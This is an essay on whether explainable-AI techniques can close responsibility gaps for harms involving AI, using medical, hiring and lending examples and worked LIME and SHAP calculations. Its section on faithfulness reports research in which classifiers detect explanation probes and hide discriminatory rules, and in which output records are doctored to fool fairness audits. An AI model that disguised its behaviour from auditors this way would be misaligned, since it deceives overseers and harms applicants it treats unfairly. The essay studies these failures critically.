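# Can explainable AI close the responsibility gap?

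## The responsibility gap, the knowledge condition and the explanation techniques

A responsibility gap occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a harm and no human can fairly be held morally responsible for it. Philosophers have debated such gaps since 2004, at first for learning machines in general and later for autonomous weapons, medical software and systems that help companies and officials make decisions about people. Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of techniques meant to help people understand why an AI system produces its outputs.

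Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic without a pathologist relies on an AI system's reading of a biopsy and sends a healthy patient for cancer treatment. The nurse had no way to spot the error, and the engineers who built the system could not have foreseen it.

If ignorance excuses everyone involved, nobody is to blame for the serious harm the patient has suffered. The apparent remedy is to supply the missing knowledge. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes an aim of the XAI field as making it easier to attribute responsibility to the humans who develop and deploy a system. This could fail because an explanation supplies the wrong knowledge, or because the people involved lack something other than knowledge.

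### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they know about and control, and that learning machines behave in ways their makers and users can neither predict nor control. He concluded that some of what these machines do is nobody's responsibility.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, or through common understanding in the case of a candle, because an operator who knows what the machine will do can decide how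 to use it. Matthias explains this custom with a principle from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza that holding someone responsible is fair only if she has control. Control requires that she know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

People are less responsible for outcomes they have less control over. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle drops into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

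Matthias then considers a vehicle that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and steers by comparing new pictures with old ones. Again it falls into a hole, but this time no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision that led to the fall rested on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias finds the same pattern in everyday machines. A lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. A robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

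Matthias traces the loss of control through the history of programming, as the programmer's role changes "from coder to creator of software organisms". A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect, explain and correct it, and every error is the programmer's own. Expert systems stored their knowledge as written facts and rules that people could still read. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so observers can only give it test cases and watch what comes out. Systems that learn by trial and error while in use reduce control further, because the designer has to allow mistakes for the system to learn.

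Matthias argues that human supervision often cannot restore control, either because the machine has information that its supervisor lacks or because it acts too fast, like a program steering sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. In the cancer case, people built such diagnostic systems for places without a human expert, and nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every reading. Matthias concludes that society has to face the gap because it is unwilling to do without these machines.

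The argument is weakest where it moves from one particular action to everything that surrounds it. Nobody could have predicted that this lift would strand this man on this day, but the manufacturer chose to sell a lift that learns by making mistakes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for that sale if it failed to advertise the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but for blame it may be the main point, since most people who deploy an unpredictable system know that it is unpredictable. Matthias also writes that a statistic such as 97 per cent of lifts running within one per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against error, and so no useful answer to the responsibility question. But a buyer who knows the error rate knows something about what harm to expect.

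Explanation techniques directly address one part of the argument, that the system's weights are unreadable. They help less when the system keeps learning in use, because an accurate explanation of its behaviour on Monday may no longer hold on Friday.

### Blame, answerability and the four gaps

Calling someone responsible can mean that she is answerable or that she is blameworthy. Matthias mentions both senses without separating them, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. A person is answerable if others may fairly demand that she explain and justify what she did. She is blameworthy if she is a fitting target of resentment, indignation and similar attitudes.

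Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. Over several weeks, the agent repeatedly declines one student's requests for supervision. If the student demands an answer, the head of the group can give two kinds. She can justify the pattern by showing that the declined meetings mattered less than the work that declining them made room for, in which case nothing went wrong. Or she can offer the excuse that, although her instructions to the agent should have set supervision apart from routine mail, she could not reasonably have known that they didn't. An excuse accepts that there was a fault but shows that the person is not to blame for it. Baum and colleagues name blameless ignorance as such an excuse, and it is the one that responsibility gaps depend on. In such a gap, everybody has a good excuse, though some of them may still owe the victim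 an answer.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives explanation a second purpose because it is owed to the people a decision affects. A judge who extends a prison term because a system recommended it needs to understand the recommendation, both to know what she is doing and because the prisoner is entitled to ask her why. On this view, a readable machine is only a means to the explanation that matters morally, which is the one the judge gives the prisoner.

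Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A culpability gap arises when people cause an avoidable harm but all have a legitimate excuse, as when a partly automated car crashes and no single driver, programmer or regulator could have predicted or prevented it. A moral accountability gap arises when people lose the everyday ability to explain themselves to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Officials also have a duty to explain their conduct to a public forum, and a public accountability gap arises when an agency's discretion passes to programmers and private contractors whose work the public never sees. The active responsibility gap is forward-looking and arises when engineers, managers or soldiers do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm from a system, or lack the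 training or the will to carry it out.

An explanation technique could help close one of these gaps but not another. A doctor who later learns why the system misread a scan can explain the error to the patient, but this does not make her culpable for a mistake she could not have caught at the time. No technique will help a citizen whose government has bought a system from a company that refuses to disclose how it works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suspect that promoters of XAI overlook such social and political causes and treat responsibility gaps as a fault that better engineering can repair. They also point out that bureaucracies and large companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each decision that no one's share is enough to blame them.

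They read Matthias's problem as a culpability gap and call Matthias a fatalist about it, in contrast to the "deflationists", who deny that it is a real problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still describes the debate as running between these two positions. The discussion below is mainly about blameworthiness, because ignorance threatens it most directly and providing knowledge seems most likely to help there.

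### The conditions of responsibility

Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that a person could influence what happened. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that she knew, or should have known, enough about her act and its likely results. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) treats causation as a separate condition and states all three formally, which makes it easier to see what an explanation could change.

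Write A for the choice that faces an agent and a for the option she takes, so that "A = a" means that she took that option. Write O for the matter at stake and o for the way it turned out. For the nurse, A is what to do about the system's reading and a is to act on it at once; O is whether a healthy patient undergoes cancer treatment, and o is that she does. The agent is responsible for O = o if three things hold:

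- **Control:** she had control over A = a.
- **Causation:** A = a caused O = o.
- **Knowledge:** she believes that she could have avoided being responsible for O = o by taking some other option, A = a′.

The last line is circular as it stands, since it uses the word it is meant to help define. Beckers removes the circle with probabilities. The knowledge condition holds if, for some alternative a′,

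Pr(O = o | [A ← a]) > Pr(O = o | [A ← a′]).

Pr is the probability the agent assigns before she acts, the upright bar means "given that", and the arrow means that she sets the choice to one option or the other. The condition is that she thought the outcome more likely if she acted as she did than if she did something else. Suppose the nurse thinks a needless treatment has a 5 per cent chance of happening if she acts on the reading and a 1 per cent chance if she first sends the sample to a hospital in the city. The condition then holds. If she believes that the system never errs, no alternative looks safer to her, and the condition fails.

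Beckers adds a clause for cases where the outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does. Ten marksmen in a firing squad may each believe that the prisoner will die even if they don't shoot, so that no single shot changes the probability of death. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would then be responsible. Under the added clause, an agent in such a case also meets the condition if she could have made it less likely that her own act would be among the causes of the outcome. The clause matters in offices where several people approve a system's recommendation in turn, each sure that the others will approve it regardless.

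The test for causation also allows for such cases. Roughly, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome, and if a different act would not have led to the same outcome by the same route. If two assassins' bullets strike at the same instant, both shots count as causes, although neither assassin could have saved the victim by holding fire.

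Given the nurse's figures, the knowledge condition is easy to satisfy. She need only believe that the system sometimes errs and that a safer course exists; she does not have to understand how it works. This does not yet close the gap, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame. A person must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, what it prevented and how burdensome the alternative would have been for the agent. If every sample takes three weeks to reach the city and most patients with a positive reading are ill, the nurse may be responsible in this weaker sense and still deserve no blame.

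Beckers designed the scheme for AI systems themselves to apply, and therefore assumes that an agent has control whenever its program runs correctly. We cannot assume this of a tired human with a queue of patients. The formula also depends only on what the agent actually believed, so a nurse who never bothered to ask whether the system makes mistakes would escape responsibility, which seems wrong.

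### Culpable ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example in which John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems to be to blame only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, and its possible consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. If John thought the button was a light switch, he appears to have an excuse.

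Coeckelbergh adds ignorance of one's instrument to this list, an item from Aristotle that later philosophers have mostly ignored. A person may know that she is estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, and for what purpose, but not know how her tool arrives at the estimate. This is normal for anyone who works with an opaque AI system.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences of an action to be responsible for them. Some require foresight of the kind of harm that occurred, while others require only foresight that someone might get hurt. Much of the disagreement over responsibility gaps stems from this one. If general foresight suffices, a hospital that installs a diagnostic system with a known rate of false alarms has foreseen the false alarms, and Matthias was wrong to dismiss statistics. If foresight must be specific, the hospital did not foresee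 the false alarm for a particular patient, and the gap remains until something reveals what is unusual about her case, which an explanation of the individual reading might do.

Ignorance also fails as an excuse if it was the person's own fault. John may have thrown away the booklet that the gym gave him on his first day, or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". Holly Smith, who wrote the classic discussion of such cases, uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what she does later is wrong. With AI systems, a benighting act could be a manager skipping the training course, a hospital not asking the vendor for error rates, or a bank buying a system nobody can interpret when an interpretable one would have worked as well.

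Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that this route to blame is much narrower than it looks. In their view, a benighting act is itself blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance came from an earlier blameworthy act. The same condition applies to that earlier act, so the chain can end only in an act that she committed while fully aware that it was wrong. Such acts are probably rare, so most people who do wrong in ignorance would be blameless. If that were right, responsibility gaps would be widespread with or without AI, and explanation techniques could close few of them.

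Most philosophers reject the conclusion, though they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Alexander Guerrero holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for doing it, even if her uncertainty is nobody's fault. William FitzPatrick holds that arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity can make ignorance culpable even in someone who never noticed these failings. George Sher and others drop the awareness requirement altogether. In Sher's example, a mother collects her children from school, gets drawn into hours of argument with the staff, and forgets the dog in the hot car. She bears the dog no ill will and has broken no earlier duty, but she seems to be at fault because she should and could have remembered. On this view, a person meets the knowledge condition if she was aware of the relevant facts, or if she should and could have been, given the evidence,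 her opportunity to take it in and her mental capacities.

The phrase "knew, or should have known" in the knowledge condition follows that view. Neil Levy criticizes this view, arguing that people can fairly be expected to do only what they see reason to do. An overseer (the human who receives a system's output and can accept, change or reject it) may have worked for years with a system that never gave her cause for doubt. By Levy's reasoning, she would not be to blame for failing to look more closely on the day it failed. On the opposing view, her blame would depend on whether a competent person in her place would have looked, and whether she had the time.

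If the second view is right, XAI affects blame in two ways. An overseer who reads and understands an explanation may gain the awareness that blame requires. If she could have opened the explanation but did not, her ignorance may become a fault instead of an excuse. The second effect is a little suspicious because it does not require anyone to learn anything, so a company could shift blame to its staff simply by adding an "explain" button to the screen. Whether that would be fair depends on what staff would have learned by pressing the button.

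### Four questions for each case

Four questions, drawn up here for the purpose, turn these conditions into something one can put to an overseer's situation.

1. What will the system do?
2. Why did it give this output?
3. Is that ground morally acceptable?
4. Could the overseer still act otherwise?

The first three questions belong to the knowledge condition. "What will the system do?" is about the consequences of relying on the system, so it bears on Matthias's worry about prediction. A person can sometimes answer it without any explanation. The nurse, for example, can estimate from a long record of tested readings roughly how often the system will mislead her, but not when.

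XAI researchers have mostly tried to answer the question "Why did it give this output?", which is about the instrument. A good answer may also help with prediction. If the nurse learned that a smudge on the slide had caused the reading, she would know to distrust that reading and the next one from a dirty slide.

Even a complete answer to that question leaves the moral question open. Coeckelbergh gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan only because of the neighbourhood he lives in. A bank clerk could learn that the refusal was based on his address and still see nothing wrong with it, or she could suspect a wrong but know too little about the neighbourhood to say what it was. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires her to judge the refusal wrong or only to know the facts that make it wrong. On the second view, an explanation gives her most of the knowledge that blame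 requires, provided it includes the morally relevant facts.

The control condition concerns whether the overseer could still act otherwise. Automated missile defences exist because people are too slow to respond to some attacks, so even a commander who understood the system perfectly would have no time to overrule it. Coeckelbergh also mentions the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, who fought an automatic system that kept pushing the plane's nose down. They did not know why it was doing so. Knowledge and control are hard to separate in this case, because a pilot who knew the cause might have known what to switch off. An explanation can therefore increase control, but only if it arrives in time to act on.

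### Kinds of explanation technique

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the techniques and sorts them by how people obtain an explanation and how much it covers. A transparent model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short points scale. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that people cannot follow. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a decision to refuse someone credit, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole.

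The two distinctions are independent of each other. Anyone can inspect a points scale as a whole or use it to trace a single score. With an unreadable model, an analyst may build a simpler model that imitates it, either for all cases or only for those close to a particular case. Mittelstadt warns against calling such an imitation an explanation. People can use it to derive statements about the original model, but those statements are only as good as the imitation. A local imitation is accurate for only part of the model's behaviour, and the analyst has to trade the size of that part against the simplicity of the account and the insight it gives.

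This limit means that an overseer who trusts a plausible but inaccurate explanation may have a better excuse against blame than one who had no explanation at all, because she looked into the matter and was misinformed. A transparent model avoids that danger, but people can hold only so much in mind at once, so they can currently grasp a whole model only if it is relatively simple, with few inputs and few interactions among them.

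## Hiring and explanations by feature scores

In hiring, the overseer usually has time to disagree with the system. A manager who receives a ranked list of applicants can read the applications, overrule the ranking or interview someone, so the control condition is easy to meet. If there is still a responsibility gap, the likely cause is that the manager lacks knowledge, which an explanation might supply.

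### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanations can close the gap. In their example, April applies for a management post, and Herbert, the human resources manager, decides who gets it. If he rejected her because she is a Black woman, he would clearly be to blame. Suppose instead that an automated system ranks April last because of her race and sex, and drops her application. She suffers the same wrong, but no person excluded her.

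Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to blame. A manager who expects blame for a discriminatory decision has a motive to decide carefully. April also seems entitled to direct her anger at a person who can admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, and that isn't unjust. But people built and chose the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust to leave her with nobody to blame.

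The people who developed or bought the system are the obvious candidates for blame. They did not decide on April's application, so they could be responsible for its rejection only indirectly, through some earlier fault. Baum and colleagues argue that there is often no such fault to find. So many people contribute to a commercial system that it may be unclear who did what, and companies can exploit the confusion. Each contributor may also have been unable to foresee the outcome. Developers often have no data on protected traits such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias based on them, and good overall statistics can hide unfair treatment of a small group. Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, adds in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* that a bias may appear only where race and gender combine. An independent body could then, in good faith, certify a system that mistreats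 Black women. Finally, the system may be the least biased one anybody could build, in which case its developers would have done nothing wrong, even though a few applicants still lose out unfairly.

Baum and colleagues conclude that often the system should only recommend and a human should decide. They allow exceptions where little is at stake, as with film recommendations, or where handing control to a human would take too long, as with self-driving cars that are clearly safer than human drivers.

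The case of the least biased system is a problem for this conclusion. If even the fairest system available rejects April by mistake, putting Herbert in charge gives her someone to blame but does not make her rejection any less likely, unless he can spot the mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that Baum co-wrote, warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Some evidence suggests that recruiters can help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports fairer results between men and women when recruiters worked with AI recommendations than when they searched by hand without them. The recruiters reduced bias both when choosing from the recommended candidates and when searching for more afterwards.

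Suppose Herbert makes the decision, and the system recommends against April because of a hidden bias. An accrediting body has approved the system, so Herbert reasonably believes that it is fair, and he follows the recommendation. Whether he is responsible depends on how we describe what he did. If John in the gym mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, he is responsible for pressing the button but not for injuring Mary, although he did both in a single act. Similarly, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he knew that he was rejecting her but was in no position to know that this was discrimination.

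An explanation could change that. If Herbert reads that April's race and sex lowered her score, he knows that he would be discriminating by following the recommendation. The system may instead have used features such as her university, hobbies and postcode as proxies for a protected trait. Baum and colleagues expect a list of proxies to look either suspicious or irrelevant. Herbert may notice that the university is historically Black, and he can then check how the system rates candidates with otherwise similar profiles. They do not claim this will always work. If Herbert has never heard that such systems can discriminate, the list may mean nothing to him, and the blame may fall on whoever failed to prepare him for the job.

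### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on bias. Suppose Herbert has read the ten best-ranked applications and puts April among the top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be faulty or biased, or it may have detected something he missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell whether he would wrong April by following the system or harm the company by overruling it. Baum and colleagues infer that his decision is arbitrary either way, and that he is not directly responsible for it.

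They present a dilemma for anyone who wants a human to decide with the help of an unexplained system. If the human and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and the human's own reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation leaves him without the knowledge he needs to decide responsibly.

Both halves of the dilemma can be challenged. A second opinion that agrees with Herbert's can still be useful because it gives him more reason for confidence. And his choice is not always arbitrary when he cannot tell who is right. Interviewing April takes an hour, while excluding her may lose the company the best candidate and do her an injustice, so he has a good reason to keep her in the running. Baum and colleagues consider whether Herbert could trust whichever party has the better track record. They accept that this sometimes works, but point out that it is hard to establish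 who has chosen well in the past when the task is to find the best applicant. Their argument is most convincing at the end of the process, when Herbert has to choose one person and no interviews remain.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs what Baum and colleagues call a reason explanation, which presents the considerations for and against a recommendation. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. A person who eats spinach because she thinks it is rich in iron has a motivating reason but not a normative one, because she is wrong about the iron. A reason explanation should report the system's motivating reasons, so that Herbert can check whether they are good ones. Baum and colleagues use "motivating reasons" here to mean information that played a certain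 role in producing the output, without supposing that the system thinks.

With such an explanation, Herbert could find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts, for example because he has credited April with more experience than she has, or about how the facts bear on the decision. In the paper's most elaborate example, Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the university. The system therefore gives her no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, gives her no credit for the degree either, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. The bribe is a "disabler", because it cancels another reason, and it is also a reason in its own right. If Herbert learned only the counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he could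 not tell which role the bribe had played.

Baum and colleagues leave building such explanations to future work. They admit that a neural network may contain nothing resembling a reason, or may rely on reasons too complex for people to grasp. They propose approximating the network with a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants and whose reasons people can state. They suggest LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, as a starting point.

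### How LIME and SHAP score features

Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, does this by trial. To explain April's result, a program makes many altered copies of her application, runs each one through the hiring system and records the outputs. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of the features that comes close to those outputs, and it gives most importance to the copies that most resemble the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If f is the hiring system and g the simple substitute, LIME chooses the g that minimises

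Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

Here x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger the closer that copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of features g uses.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. The features are the players, and they share the difference between this applicant's score and the score the system would give on average if it knew nothing about the applicant. The calculation reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. Because the change may depend on what the system already knows, SHAP averages over every possible order. The score for feature i, its Shapley value, is

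φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second bracket is the change in the score when i is added to S.

For example, a hypothetical system scores applicants from 0 to 1 on two features, their experience and whether they have a career gap.

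| What the system knows about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 0.40 |
| Experience alone | 0.60 |
| Career gap alone | 0.30 |
| Experience and career gap | 0.35 |

If experience comes first, it raises the score by 0.20, and the gap then lowers it by 0.25. If the gap comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10, and experience then raises it by 0.05. The Shapley values are the averages:

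- **Experience:** ½ (0.20 + 0.05) = +0.125
- **Career gap:** ½ (−0.10 − 0.25) = −0.175

The feature scores add up to −0.05, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.35 and the baseline of 0.40. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

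Herbert would learn from these two numbers that the gap hurt the applicant more than her experience helped her, but not how. In this system, the gap reduces the value of experience from 0.20 to 0.05. Another system might give 0.525 for experience alone and 0.225 for the gap alone, with the other two scores unchanged. The gap then lowers every applicant's score by 0.175, whatever her experience, yet the Shapley values are again +0.125 and −0.175. A reason explanation would have to distinguish between these systems, because Herbert might accept a deduction for a gap but see no sense in discounting the experience of everyone who has one.

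Herbert also can't tell from the scores whether the career gap stands in for sex. The calculation doesn't use sex, so the scores would be the same whether nearly everyone with a gap was a mother who had stayed at home with small children or men and women had gaps equally often. To find out, he needs data about the applicants.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for lending that uses such data. Suppose that women make up 40 per cent of applicants but 85 per cent of those with a career gap. The odds that an applicant is a woman are 2 to 3 overall and 17 to 3 given a career gap, so the gap multiplies the odds by 8.5. This multiplier, the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the gap indicates that an applicant is a woman. Sharma prefers it to a fixed percentage because the same percentage is far harder to reach for a small group. Suppose a feature counted as a proxy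 only if at least 95 per cent of the people who have it belonged to the group. It would need a Bayes factor of at least 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3 per cent.

Each company would still have to decide how high a factor to tolerate. Sharma notes that lenders accept credit scores as legitimate even though the scores clearly differ between groups. So whether it is wrong to use the career gap also depends on whether a gap is at all related to how well someone will do the job.

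Several features together can also form a proxy. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give the example of Yahya, whom a system classes as a good credit risk. The explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his reason for borrowing (a car) and his marital status (single). It does not mention sex, but the data include no women who are single and borrowing for a car, so it can apply only to men. Under their definitions, identifying a proxy requires background knowledge that connects the features to the protected trait.

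### Faithfulness and manipulation

The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the output, but they might not be. With twenty features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. To leave a feature out, programs commonly fill in values from other people and treat the features as independent. This can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with twenty years of experience, and the explanation then depends partly on how the system treats them.

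In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built classifiers that judged real people only by race or sex, but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. With one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy as the most important feature for every test case in two datasets on crime, and for 91 per cent of cases in a dataset on German borrowers. SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the trick worked on 84 to 100 per cent of cases, but with two it worked on only 67 and 71 per cent in the crime datasets. The classifiers designed to fool SHAP also applied the original discriminatory rule less reliably, agreeing with it in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases.

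*SHLIME* (2025) combines the two methods to resist the attack, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the original set-up with a new explanation method that works despite the disguise. But scores can also mislead without a disguise. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only how they presented the data to SHAP. When they replaced exact ages with twelve age bands, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth for one person in a dataset on American incomes. In other cases it fell by as many as twenty places. When they merged White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category, the importance of race could drop almost to zero. An analyst might make either change for innocent reasons, but a company that fears a lawsuit could choose whichever version looks best.

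Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, manipulated the record of a system's outputs. Their method keeps the list of scores but swaps the people attached to them, a few places at a time, until the disadvantaged group appears to do better. On medical data about diabetes, the SHAP score for sex fell to effectively zero, so an auditor who trusted it would have been relying on results that the system never gave. In one run, the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions went from 0.47 to −0.01. Three other fairness measures moved further from their ideal values in that run, so an auditor who checked several might still have become suspicious.

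Even when nobody interferes, faithfulness is hard to measure. Researchers usually alter features and check whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure of this kind that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares methods across several models and measures, and gives a common version of SHAP an overall rank of 3.74, against 5.51 and 5.67 for two versions of LIME, where lower is better. But a method can rank better than others and still explain poorly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, and was not significant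 for the direction of its effect. Internal features of a language model are very different from the entries on a job application, so these results are weak evidence about hiring systems. They are still a reason to test importance and direction separately, since Herbert needs to know whether a career gap helped or hurt.

All these tests are indirect because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, there is no true set of scores to compare a method's scores with.

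### Robbins's objection

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, considers this a fundamental problem. Robbins first divides the outputs of AI systems into those that someone can verify independently of the system and those that no one can. For example, a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. The result of a game can also vindicate a move, as when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after a move that looked like a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. The non-verifiable outputs include texts and pictures from generative AI, and what Robbins calls "ideals", such as the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, someone else might have done better, and members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for European law. An overseer who has to catch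 unfair results needs some idea of what a fair result is, and in hiring it is unclear whether she should adopt the system supplier's definition of fairness.

Robbins thinks explanations of verifiable outputs have no moral use, because a doctor who can order a biopsy already has the control she needs. Such explanations may still be useful for science if they draw attention to a feature of moles that nobody had connected with cancer. When a decision involves ideals, as in hiring, the considerations behind it matter more, because we judge the decision by them. An explanation that reported them correctly would therefore be valuable.

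Robbins denies that we could ever know whether an explanation matches how a model reached its decision. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot put into words. An explanation in human terms translates such a pattern, but the people who receive it cannot check the translation, just as someone who knows no German cannot judge whether "have a nice day" is a good translation of a German sentence. Robbins compares XAI in hiring to an outside committee that sees the applications and the name of the person hired, then guesses what the real committee was thinking without speaking to it. This places "an opaque process on top of an opaque process". A system that has no information about race may also infer it from a combination of features that nobody would recognise as indicating race. Robbins concludes that these explanations have no ethical value, and that people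 who need to understand a decision should avoid black-box models altogether.

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins 2019) argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that if we know them, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. But a company can know which grounds are forbidden without knowing every good one. Herbert could not write down everything that makes a good manager, but he knows that race must not count against April, and to catch discrimination he needs only the list of forbidden grounds.

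### Exposing a forbidden ground

The complaint about translation is too strong in one respect. The Shapley values in the example above come from simple arithmetic on four outputs of the system, and anyone can repeat it. They summarise how the system behaves when its inputs change, and Herbert can test a claim about that behaviour by changing an application and running it again. Robbins is right that this does not reveal the pattern inside the system, but Herbert does not need to know the pattern to show that an applicant's sex counts against her. He only needs to show that changing her recorded sex, and nothing else, raises her score.

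Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down graduates of women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations of the tool's rejections would have pointed to neutral features such as technical skills and concealed the role of sex. This is conjecture, and whether it is right depends largely on what the explanation treats as a feature. When LIME explains a decision about a text, it can score each word separately, and a negative score for "women's" would have been hard to miss. A negative score for a college's name would have been less revealing, because the reader would have to know that the college admits only women.

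An imperfect explanation can therefore expose a forbidden ground, but it cannot rule one out. If a score points to race, Herbert has a reason to investigate, and he can do so even if the method is often wrong. If the score for race is close to zero, he learns little, because a disguised classifier, a merged category or a doctored record could produce the same score. Robbins's conclusion holds for a company that uses feature scores to certify its system as fair, but not for an overseer who uses them to look for problems.

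In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether overseers do in fact notice. Crowd workers predicted whether people would repay a loan on time, with help from a system that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that stated the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which might be a women's college. Each participant judged two sets of ten profiles with the system's predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. Before the second set, the researchers told everyone about the system's bias, and they told some of those who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with women.

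The explanations helped participants notice unfairness when gender was listed, but not when university served as a proxy for it. This counts against the hope that proxies will arouse suspicion, at least among people who haven't been warned. Participants who saw universities became more aware of the unfairness if they were told about both the bias and the link between university and gender, or if they had an explanation together with part of this information. They then also made more favourable predictions for women. Baum and colleagues had made their claim conditional on background knowledge, and the experiment supports that condition more than the claim itself. An experienced recruiter may know more about universities than a crowd worker.

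The other, more troubling finding is that explanations made participants more likely to follow the system's biased predictions, even when the screen showed gender and they recognised the bias. Participants answered the fairness survey after making their decisions, so some may have noticed the bias only when asked about it. But those who noticed it in time and followed the system anyway could no longer claim ignorance as an excuse. For them, the explanation closed the responsibility gap, but it also left the women they assessed worse off than no explanation would have.

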